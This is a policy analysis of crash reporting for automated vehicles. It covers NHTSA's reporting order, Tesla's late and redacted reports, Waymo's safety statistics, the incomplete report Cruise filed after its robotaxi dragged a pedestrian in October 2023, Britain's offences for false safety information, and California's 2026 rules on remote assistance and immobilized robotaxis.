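NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year from an average of 110 companies. Its estimate includes 3,704 initial reports of Level 2 crashes and 5,425 of ADS crashes, of which 2,810 would be urgent enough for the five-day deadline. The remaining 445 are updates. Level 2 systems are on millions of cars and robotaxis are still a small fleet, so the larger number for ADS vehicles reflects the reporting rules and the quality of the sensors more than any difference in danger.

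At about two hours per report, reporting takes an estimated 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order. NHTSA puts the labour cost at roughly $2.4 million for the industry, or about $22,000 per company. Some manufacturers disputed the estimate of hours, but even triple that cost would be small for carmakers.

### What NHTSA has done with the reports

The best evidence that the order is useful is that investigators use the reports. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after finding four crashes reported under the order that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of those crashes killed a pedestrian. The four reports were enough to suggest that the cameras might have trouble in poor visibility, though they would be useless for calculating a crash rate.

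A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the same software broke traffic laws, mostly at junctions. The document that opened the case lists crash reports by number alongside complaints from drivers. NHTSA also investigated Waymo in 2024 over cars that had hit gates, chains and similar obstacles. Most were low-speed collisions of a kind that robotaxi companies must report but makers of Level 2 systems need not. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles.

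NHTSA might have found these problems without the order, because it also reads drivers' complaints and news stories. But a driver who complains about a crash in fog may not know which software was running, and the order's form has a field for that.

### Late, missing and unverified reports

#### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. It filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

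NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists 123 reports that may have been late. NHTSA asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash and, for reports where Tesla had named the source as an "Internal Data Process Review", what an employee did. It also asked about system outages and about communication modules in the cars that may not have worked properly. Tesla had until 6 November to reply.

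The date of notice matters because the reporting deadline runs from then, not from the date of the crash. Suppose a car sends its crash data to a company's server on 1 March, but a faulty database query means no employee sees it until 1 June. The company could argue that it learned of the crash in June. NHTSA could answer that information "received" from any internal source in any form includes data stored on a server. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, so the three-month difference could add about $2.5 million in penalties for a single report.

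According to the same letter, NHTSA had information alleging that customers had told Tesla about crashes with its driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla might never have reported some of them. This would be more worrying than late reporting, because outsiders have no way to count crashes that are never reported to the agency.

#### Makers that do not look

Tesla could at least receive data from its cars. NHTSA warns that many Level 2 systems record little about a crash and send even less to the manufacturer. Even if the owner phones the dealer about an inflated air bag, the company may not know that the order covers the crash unless the owner mentions that driver assistance was in use.

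Some companies have equipment that collects data from their cars but use it for purposes other than crash reporting. Ford learned of a fatal crash from social media, even though it had active programs that collected data from its cars to evaluate the driver-assistance system. Federal crash investigators, quoted by Consumer Reports, found that Ford never intended those programs to meet the order's requirements and had not designed them to transmit crash data. The order allows this because it requires a company to report what it knows but not to find out more, even after the company has filed an incomplete report.

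The order gives companies little incentive to install crash alerts. An alert costs money and produces more reports, which journalists may then count against the company, and the order doesn't reward the company for installing one.

#### Nobody checks the facts first

NHTSA publishes the reports largely as the companies wrote them. Some companies have entered the wrong type of automation, calling a Level 2 system an ADS or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct these errors.

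Errors can exaggerate harm as well as hide it. In September 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph with two riders inside. One rider alleged having sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a third-party copy of the report, lists the outcome as a minor injury with hospitalization. The rider may well have been hurt, but if a human driver had hit the same pothole, the incident would probably not appear in any crash database, even if a passenger later saw a doctor.

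Reporting on the basis of an allegation is appropriate for an early warning, but anyone counting injuries has to read the narrative, the free-text account of what happened. A company can leave the worst part out of the narrative, as Cruise did in October 2023.

### What the public could not read

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA's staff still see the full reports, so redaction doesn't weaken the early warning. It does limit what everyone else can see, including state governments, with which NHTSA says it cannot share the confidential parts.

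Tesla redacted the narratives in its robotaxi crash reports until May 2026, when it refiled all 17 reports, covering July 2025 to March 2026, with the text restored. Electrek, which had repeatedly criticised the redactions, complained that readers had been unable to tell whether other drivers had caused the crashes or the software had failed.

Teleoperators were driving in two of the Tesla robotaxi crashes. In July 2025, a robotaxi would not move forward and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. A teleoperator took control and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another teleoperator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both appeared in the public data as ADS crashes because the software had been engaged within the 30 seconds before each crash. Anyone who used the redacted reports to judge Tesla's software was therefore partly judging its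 teleoperators' driving.

It is hard to see what trade secret Tesla was protecting by withholding its crash narratives. A company might reasonably want to hide how its software ranks possible paths, but the order lets it bracket that sentence and leave the rest public. NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality requests narrow. Tesla later published all 17 narratives, which suggests that most of the text had never needed protection.

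Electrek (2026) reported that after a crash in Houston, Tesla recorded in a separate data field that a remote operator had been driving, and counted it as the third such crash. A separate field is better than a narrative for disclosing this, because the order doesn't let companies claim that the field is confidential.

Tesla has continued to redact its Level 2 reports. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes where a Tesla had stopped in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted its explanation of why the cars had stopped. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports that another Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man, and that the company again confirmed driver assistance was engaged but withheld details. "Engaged" may mean that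 the software steered the car across the median, or that the driver had taken over 20 seconds earlier. Readers can't tell which happened, and the two would call for very different responses.

### Crash rates depend on the company's own mileage

The reports don't include mileage, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to get the mileage elsewhere, usually from the company whose safety is being assessed.

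Waymo has published the most detailed comparisons with human drivers. In 2025, a team of its researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published one covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports under the order and its mileage from company records. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo has since released updates covering more miles.

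The main direction of the result is probably right, because the differences are large and some of the biases work against Waymo. The company must report a crash even if it is only alleged, while many minor crashes by human drivers never reach the police. The researchers used an estimate to correct for those missing crashes. The estimate matters more for minor injuries than for serious ones, because the police attend most serious crashes.

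The comparison is weaker on deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, has argued for years that robotaxis had driven too few miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. His point holds for this study. Americans suffer about 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused about 0.7 deaths in the study's 56.7 million miles. If deaths occur independently, a fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had a roughly even chance of driving that far without one.

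The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. The average across all drivers includes people who are drunk or exhausted, often in cars without automatic emergency braking. Beating that average is worthwhile, but a city choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional in a new car would want a different benchmark.

The available mileage for Tesla's robotaxis is a poor match for their reported crashes. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported that Electrek estimated one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate. Electrek divided about 800,000 paid miles by 14 crashes. But at least one crash happened with no passenger on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, so it probably occurred during unpaid miles. Including unpaid miles would lower the crash rate, but only Tesla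 knows by how much.

The same problem affects Tesla's Level 2 cars on a larger scale. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's newsletter, gives figures that add up to 950 crashes in which an air bag inflated in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. The newsletter compares the increase with Tesla's own mileage and concludes that the cars became less safe. They may have, but the share of driving on city streets also rose. Tesla had also told NHTSA in 2025 that it had repaired its data collection, so some of the increase could be crashes that it would previously have missed.

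A fleet's crash rate is reliable only to the extent that its crash and mileage counts cover the same driving. A company that publishes its mileage voluntarily can also stop publishing it, or change which miles it includes, just after a bad year.

### What NHTSA declined to change

NHTSA had a chance to fix some of this in 2026, when it needed approval from the White House budget office to keep collecting the reports. It received 14 comments, four of them from one person. Most supported the order but asked for changes. NHTSA replied in May and left the order unchanged.

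#### The requests

Consumer Reports wanted fewer redactions and a strong presumption that the details of a crash on a public road are public. It also wanted any company that can receive data from its cars, or monitor their performance, to be required to use that ability to identify crashes. This requirement would directly address the Ford problem. It would work less well for makers whose cars don't send data, and might discourage them from adding a connection, unless NHTSA also set a minimum standard for recording and transmitting crashes.

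IIHS, the insurers' research body, asked for standardized mileage data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), a trade group whose members make about 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, had commented on the order since its first year. In 2026 it raised concerns about the definitions and the estimated workload, and asked for five business days to file reports instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused the longer deadline, noting that companies can file early to avoid a weekend.

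Marsh (2026), chief executive of a smaller company, Robo Shepherd, argued in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* that the definition of "crash" includes many events that a manufacturer cannot influence, such as those where its vehicle is stationary. It does, though the 2025 amendment already filters out many of them. NHTSA kept the definition because it is broad and objective, so companies do not have to judge whether an event qualifies. Discarding a report about a parked car is easier than recovering one that a company decided not to write, and California's experience with disengagements supports NHTSA's choice.

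#### Near misses

NHTSA refused to collect reports of near misses and successful automatic interventions, saying that they would add to the companies' work and that it wanted to concentrate on the kinds of report that have most informed its investigations. The second reason is a little circular, because NHTSA has never collected near-miss reports under the order and so cannot know how useful they would have been to its investigations.

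Recent robotaxi problems make the gap look more serious. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes Waymo cars that drove through construction zones at speed, which led to a recall of thousands of vehicles, and others that repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. If such a car neither hits anything nor causes a collision, the order requires no report, even if a child had to jump out of the way. NHTSA has to learn of the incident from a complaint, a city or a video.

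Still, the objection about workload has some merit. "Near miss" is harder to define than "crash", and a cautious company could file thousands of reports about hard braking. A short list of specific events to report, such as passing a stopped school bus, would avoid most of this problem. NHTSA did not discuss such a list in its reply.

#### Mileage

NHTSA said the order does not collect mileage because it is an early-warning system, not meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The agency said that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to the reporting burden, and that investigators can ask a company for its mileage when they need it.

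This describes the order's purpose accurately, but the reporting burden is a weak reason not to collect mileage from ADS fleets. NHTSA expects about 67 ADS companies to report. If each spent two hours a month sending one mileage figure, that would add about 1,600 hours a year to the reporting burden, an increase of 8%. The operators already count their miles, and California required test fleets to report them car by car for more than a decade. Mileage is harder to collect for Level 2 systems because some manufacturers don't know when their customers switch them on.

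Mileage data would also help with early warning. If a fleet's crashes double in a month, an investigator would want to know right away whether its mileage doubled too.

#### Verification

Some commenters wanted independent checks on the reports. NHTSA replied that extra verification would make the reports more expensive and delay information that it wants while the evidence is fresh. It considered the more elaborate proposals, including real-time third-party checks and tamper-proof digital ledgers, outside the scope of an incident-reporting scheme. It added that it already compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints, and investigates some crashes itself.

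Delay is a good reason not to check every report before a company files it, but checking a sample afterwards would delay nothing. An auditor could compare 200 reports a year with the vehicles' own logs, and could also search the logs for crashes that the company had not reported. The comparison with police records can find missing crashes too, but mainly the ones serious enough for the police to attend.

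### A permanent rule is still only a plan

The order applies only to the companies it lists, and the 2025 version, issued on 24 April 2025, expires after three years. NHTSA has long intended to turn the order into a regulation, which would last until the agency formally repealed it. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Honigman written before the 2025 amendment extended the order, said that NHTSA had announced a proposal for the coming November, meaning November 2025 at the latest.

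In May 2026, NHTSA was still only "planning" the rule, and in its reply to the comments it described what may happen "if" it publishes a proposal. Two months later, its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that he hoped to finish a different project, standards for how self-driving cars should behave, before President Trump's term ends. The published interview does not mention crash reporting. Unless NHTSA extends the order again or adopts the rule, the duty to report will lapse in April 2028.

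## The incomplete Cruise crash report of October 2023

On 3 October 2023, Cruise filed a crash report with NHTSA within the one-day deadline that then applied. The report covered a robotaxi's collision with a pedestrian but left out that the car then dragged her about 20 feet. The events behind this omission are unusually well documented because Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators and published the findings (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

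### The crash and the night after it

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan hit a woman who had stepped into a crossing in central San Francisco against a red signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull out of traffic. The car moved off again with the woman trapped underneath and reached about 7 mph before it detected interference with a tyre and came to a final stop.

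Some people working for Cruise saw signs of the dragging almost at once. A contractor at the scene found and photographed a trail of blood and skin two to three car lengths from the car's final position. According to notes from a later internal review, one remote-assistance worker had seen and heard "the bumps", and another had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either worker, and found no conclusive evidence that senior managers knew about the dragging that night.

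Cruise's managers were preoccupied with the news coverage. Early stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong, but it ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. A fuller 45-second recording from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but no employee received an alert about it until 6:28 a.m., when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

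In the meantime, an engineering director had worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had probably moved with the woman beneath it. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a chat channel with 77 employees. A crisis meeting of more than 100 people discussed the movement at 6:00. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 and decided not to change the company's public statement. Press staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

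### What Cruise told each authority

Cruise planned to play the 45-second video at each briefing on 3 October and then wait for questions. None of its employees planned to bring up the dragging.

| Time | Authority | What happened | Did officials learn of the dragging? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | San Francisco mayor's office | Cruise played the video twice over a poor connection | An adviser noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging, according to a Cruise employee |
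| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | The video kept cutting out, and officials did not see all of it | Not in the meeting, but Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. |
| 11:30 a.m. | California DMV | Cruise and the DMV disagree about which video Cruise played | No |
| About 12:30 p.m. | California Public Utilities Commission | A Cruise employee described the crash by telephone | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire departments | The video played without trouble, as many as six times | Yes; they asked, and Cruise confirmed it |

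Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it. During the meeting, the engineer playing the video said that first responders had told Cruise to keep the car still. Some participants remember him adding that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise explained that the car had already moved with the pedestrian under it.

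The DMV's officials said the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees remembered playing the full version, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably tried to show the full video and that connection problems had kept the officials from seeing the end. The firm also considered the dispute irrelevant, since Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in words.

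The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis as a passenger service, gives its version in the *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Its analyst swore that the Cruise employee who called her neither showed nor offered her any video. The employee told the lawyers that he had offered it and she had declined, and some internal Cruise messages from that month support him. Both agree that he didn't mention the dragging.

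#### The written reports

The paralegal who drafted the report for NHTSA said he didn't know about the dragging. He sent the draft for approval to three colleagues, including the deputy general counsel and another lawyer who had just remarked that the video cut out before the car moved again. Among other changes, the reviewers replaced "launching the pedestrian" with "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending NHTSA the video.

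NHTSA asked on its form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Some Cruise employees argued afterwards that the narrative only had to cover the collision itself, but the form's wording hardly supports that reading.

In the ten-day update, Cruise repeated the same narrative and stated that there was nothing new. The paralegal had asked colleagues for news, and one replied that he had none, but he meant news of the woman's medical condition. Cruise's procedures required a second person to review the report only if the paralegal decided something had changed. Cruise first described the dragging in a report under the order on 3 November, after General Motors (GM), its majority owner, pressed for it.

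### How the omission came to light

NHTSA's staff found the dragging by watching the video. San Francisco officials saw it on the afternoon after the crash, and on 6 October Forbes quoted the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who said the car had dragged the woman. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked Cruise for the full footage on 10 October. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV a nine-minute compilation that left out the low front camera angles, which gave the clearest view of what had happened. The DMV's officials insisted on the nine-camera version and received it that day.

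It helped that Cruise had to deal with several authorities, because they shared information with each other. But they did so informally, and the DMV lost ten days. An accident with a robot in a kitchen or warehouse would rarely involve this many public bodies, and a reporting scheme for robots shouldn't depend on one of them happening to tell another.

Video helped more than anything else. Two Cruise employees who first saw the recording at the city meeting immediately noticed the second movement. But the authorities had no routine access to the car's data, so Cruise chose which recording to show, when to send it and to whom. The car automatically produced the crucial file, which was available more than eight hours before the NHTSA meeting. If Cruise had been required to send such files to every regulator as soon as they existed, a bad internet connection would not have mattered.

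A duty to update works when a company learns something after filing. It failed here because Cruise already had the missing fact when it filed the first report. A better check than asking "is there anything new?" would have been for someone who had seen the video to compare it with the narrative.

California's crash reporting rules also had a gap. Cruise concluded that it did not have to report the crash to the DMV in writing, because the state's crash form applied to cars on a testing permit and this car was on a deployment permit. The California State Assembly notes that the 2026 rules require crash reports under either permit.

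### The penalties

| Authority | Penalty | What it punished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California DMV, October 2023 | Immediate suspension of Cruise's driverless permits | Failing to disclose the second movement at the 3 October meeting, and the car's own unsafe behaviour |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding a full account of the crash for 15 days |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | Leaving the dragging out of the one-day and ten-day reports |
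| Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 and three years of supervised compliance | Filing a false record by omitting the dragging from the one-day report |

Cruise had first offered the utilities commission $75,000. According to Claims Journal (2024), the final fine of $112,500 was the most the commission could impose, at $7,500 a day, although its 2023 ruling had also cited another law with penalties of up to $100,000 per offence. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that the commission refused calls for an independent investigation.

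NHTSA's fine was probably near its legal limit too. At today's maximum daily penalty, two uncorrected reports would have cost Cruise about $1.5 million by 3 November. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report regularly on its mileage in each zip code, software updates, known traffic violations and safety benchmarks. Through the settlement, NHTSA thus obtained mileage figures from Cruise that it has declined to request from the whole industry. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

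### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm's best argument is that a company trying to hide the dragging was unlikely to send NHTSA the video on the same day or answer the city's questions about it.

Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that does include intent. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company provided a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation" of the crash. Under its agreement with prosecutors, they can take the charge to court only if Cruise breaks the terms. A company may accept such an agreement to avoid a trial, so the admission is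 weaker evidence than a verdict.

The law firm's conclusion also has limits. Its lawyers interviewed no regulators, and they heard second-hand that a Cruise employee had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. Their clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

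The briefings look more like a bad plan that went wrong than a cover-up. The written report is harder to excuse, because at least two people who received the draft knew what was missing. The utilities commission didn't have to decide whether Cruise meant to mislead it, because a company can break the commission's rule against misleading it without intending to. A reporting scheme probably needs a similar rule, with heavier penalties where prosecutors can prove intent.

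### Do penalties deter false reports?

The three fines total $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist. By the time of the first fine, eight months after the crash, Cruise had halted its driverless cars across the country, recalled the software on 950 vehicles and cut 24% of its staff. It never regained its driverless permits in California. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and confirmed in February 2025 that the service would not return.

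Losing its permits is the consequence for Cruise most likely to scare other companies into reporting honestly, if any would. But the DMV suspended the permits partly because of how the car had behaved, and might have done so even if Cruise had disclosed everything on the first morning. GM may also have had commercial reasons to leave an expensive business. One case can't show how much of the damage to Cruise came from the omission, or whether other companies now report more truthfully.

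Severe consequences can encourage concealment. Suppose losing its permits would cost a company $500 million, and regulators suspend 30% of companies that honestly report a terrible crash. The expected cost of honesty is $150 million. If regulators catch only 20% of companies that conceal facts, and suspend all of them, the expected cost of concealment is $100 million. A $2 million fine for concealment would add only $400,000. Doubling the chance of discovery to 40% would add $100 million and make honesty cheaper.

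The figures are invented, but they suggest that access to the vehicle's data would do more than a larger fine. Milder responses to honest reports would also help. In 2023 the DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. Its 2026 rules also let it restrict a fleet's size, area or hours.

### Britain's offences for false or withheld information

Quinn Emanuel counted 11 employees who had been directly or indirectly involved in the briefings and had since left Cruise, but prosecutors brought the criminal charge against the company alone. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows individuals to be held liable as well.

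Section 24 applies to companies that are legally responsible for automated vehicles or for operating them without a driver ("regulated bodies"), and to companies applying for that status. A company commits an offence if it gives the government information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to the safety of its automated vehicles, or if it withholds safety information it has a duty to provide. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a company that gave false information intended to obstruct an investigation, so a report like Cruise's would be easier to prosecute under this section than under the American charge.

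Section 25 creates a more serious offence, which applies if truthful information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. It probably would not have covered the woman in San Francisco, since the car dragged her before Cruise filed anything, but it could have applied if another Cruise car had dragged somebody the following week.

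Sections 26 and 27 extend liability to an individual the company has nominated and to senior managers. That could matter in a case like Cruise's, where a paralegal prepared the reports and the chief legal officer had not read the first two before Cruise sent them.

None of these sections was in force in mid-2026, when the official online text still labelled all of Part 1, which contains them, "prospective". Nor was section 20, which makes it an offence to ignore a formal demand for information or to answer it falsely. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by the law firm SHMA, describes a government programme to implement the Act in 2027. The permit scheme for automated passenger services began on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, so Britain can license these services before misleading the government about their safety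 becomes a crime under the Act.

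## Remote help, stopped robotaxis and California's 2026 rules

Robotaxis still need human help after a company removes the safety driver. When the software gets stuck, a remote worker advises the car, and if that fails, someone has to go out and move it. Most of this help never appeared in California's disengagement reports, which did not have to cover commercial service. The state's April 2026 rules cover some of that help.

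### How often robotaxis ask for help

The best-known figures are for Cruise and date from the weeks after its car dragged the pedestrian. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise then told CNBC that its cars started a remote session every four to five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. He added that cars often requested help before it was certain they needed it, and that many resolved the problem before anyone looked.

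Cruise's two figures are consistent. At an average city speed of 10 mph, 4.5 miles takes 27 minutes, and 3% of that is about 50 seconds of help. But a car that needs help every few miles sounds much less capable than one that drives without help 97% of the time. Neither figure shows how often the help prevented something bad. Confirming that a lane is clear and stopping the car from driving into wet concrete each count as one session.

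Companies have since disclosed less about how often their remote staff help. In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, about their remote staff, and none would say how often its cars needed help. At a Senate hearing that February, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that some of its remote workers were in the Philippines. Waymo later wrote that about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, and that roughly half worked abroad. Tesla acknowledged that its remote staff could drive a car at low speed as a last resort, as they had in the fence and barricade crashes.

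Waymo's staffing figures give a rough upper limit on how much of the time its cars get remote help. If each worker helps one car at a time and the whole fleet is on the road, the average car can get help at most 2.3% of the time. With a third of the fleet parked, the limit is 3.5%. The real share is probably well below that, because workers can't be busy every minute. Even with an exact share, we couldn't work out the number of requests, because 2% of an hour is 72 seconds, which could be one long session or two dozen short ones.

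The companies have some reason to fear that people would misread the number. A car that requests help early may be safer than one that continues when uncertain, but it would have a higher count, just as a cautious test driver made a company's disengagement rate look worse. This is a good argument against publicly ranking companies by the number, but a weaker one against reporting it confidentially to a regulator.

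California law does not require remote staff to be in the United States. The California State Assembly reports that the DMV accepts foreign driving licences for this work, and that limits on working hours apply to people who remotely drive heavy trucks but not to those who remotely drive robotaxis.

### Blocked streets and the 2025 blackout

For years, the main public evidence of stranded robotaxis came from people who happened to see them. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the state to reject Waymo's plan for citywide commercial service. Its letter, which the California State Assembly quotes, described 911 calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic for periods ranging from a few minutes to hours. The authority believed these calls covered only a fraction of the stops. Most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around,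 and many people would not think to call 911 about a stationary car.

The reports were concentrated downtown, at intersections, and on streets with public transport or bicycle routes. Some of that pattern may reflect where people were present to notice the stops. The DMV itself learned of the stops from social media and the news. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

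On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. The cars finished their trips and returned to their depots, and Waymo has since updated the software.

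Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. The blackout caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed. For example, if 1,000 cars request help within the same minute and 70 workers each take 30 seconds per request, the last car waits about seven minutes. During that time it blocks other traffic, including other robotaxis.

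An annual average would hide a failure like this, because one bad evening adds little to a year of ordinary requests. The longest wait during the worst hour was the number that mattered. Anyone who depends on a shared pool of remote workers, including makers of teleoperated home robots, has the same problem.

Officials have concentrated on driverless vehicles that interfere with emergency crews. By July 2026 the US Department of Transportation had urged developers to fix the problem, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Since 1 July California has required makers of light driverless vehicles to certify that trained staff will answer an emergency line within 30 seconds. They must also direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message. These duties are useful, but none of the state's new periodic reports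 includes how long callers actually waited.

### What California now counts

The California DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), presents system failures, immobilizations and hard braking as new safety metrics. A company's permit determines which of them it must report. The table follows the legal text in the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

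| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immobilizations | No | Monthly | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 |
| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, but only takeovers in Level 3 cars |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No, except in the permit application |
| Autonomous miles | Monthly, by car | Monthly, by car | Quarterly; by car for commercial fleets |
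| Crashes | On NHTSA's deadlines | On NHTSA's deadlines | On NHTSA's deadlines |

Most of the testing reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, or in late August 2026 if the 120 days ran from the day of adoption. For deployed cars, the first reports cover July to September. Companies must file on the last day of each quarter, but the text is unclear on whether a filing on 30 September covers the quarter ending that day.

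The rules may not last in this form. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, the Teamsters union in California has promised to sue, and some state and federal politicians want to overturn the rules. Robotaxi companies must still follow the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements.

#### Routine remote assistance

California's rules separate remote drivers, who steer or brake the car in real time, from remote assistants, who only advise it or tell it to make a safe stop.

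Remote drivers need individual permits from the California DMV. The DMV had proposed permits for remote assistants too, but dropped the idea after companies objected that assistants do not drive. It also accepted that permits would be a burden in a job with high staff turnover. Assistants still need training and a driving licence.

None of the new periodic reports covers routine remote assistance. When a company applies for a driverless permit, it has to describe what makes its cars call for help, how quickly staff respond, and the average and longest connection delays, but it doesn't have to give the number of calls. A fleet could go from one request every 500 miles to one every 5 miles without any change in its regular reports. The DMV can ask for records about particular incidents, but it first has to suspect that something happened.

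The distinction makes sense for licensing, since steering a car through a delayed video feed takes different skills from answering queries from its software. But it doesn't justify leaving those answers uncounted. If an assistant wrongly answers that a school bus is not picking up children, the car may drive past it, even though the assistant never touched the controls.

#### Immobilizations

An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue driving, and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, either at the scene or remotely. The definition has no minimum duration, so a stop counts even if a company employee drives the car away after three minutes.

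If a car blocks a lane for 50 minutes and then sets off by itself when the traffic lights come back on, the stop does not count, because nobody retrieved or drove the car. Many of the 1,593 stops in the blackout would probably not have counted, since the cars went on to finish their trips. A car that breaks down in a parking space isn't covered either, however long it stays there.

The rules are unclear on whether a stop counts as an immobilization if the car starts moving again on a remote assistant's advice. The definition seems to exclude such stops, but the California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways of removing the car. One company could follow the definition and leave these stops out, while another could follow the template and include them. The DMV should settle this before anyone compares the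 companies' reports.

The definition also gives companies an incentive to delay sending a driver. Sending one promptly clears the road sooner but adds an immobilization to the company's record, whereas waiting another 20 minutes for remote assistance to work may avoid one. Counting every lane stop of more than two minutes, however it ended, would remove that incentive, and the blackout figures show that such a count is possible.

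For commercial cars, the duty to report begins "after receipt of notice" of an immobilization. Unlike NHTSA's order, the DMV's rule does not define notice. This may matter little for Waymo, which monitors its own fleet. A company that sells driverless cars to private owners could know much less about when its cars are immobilized, and its reports on those cars may also leave out the date, time, location and vehicle number.

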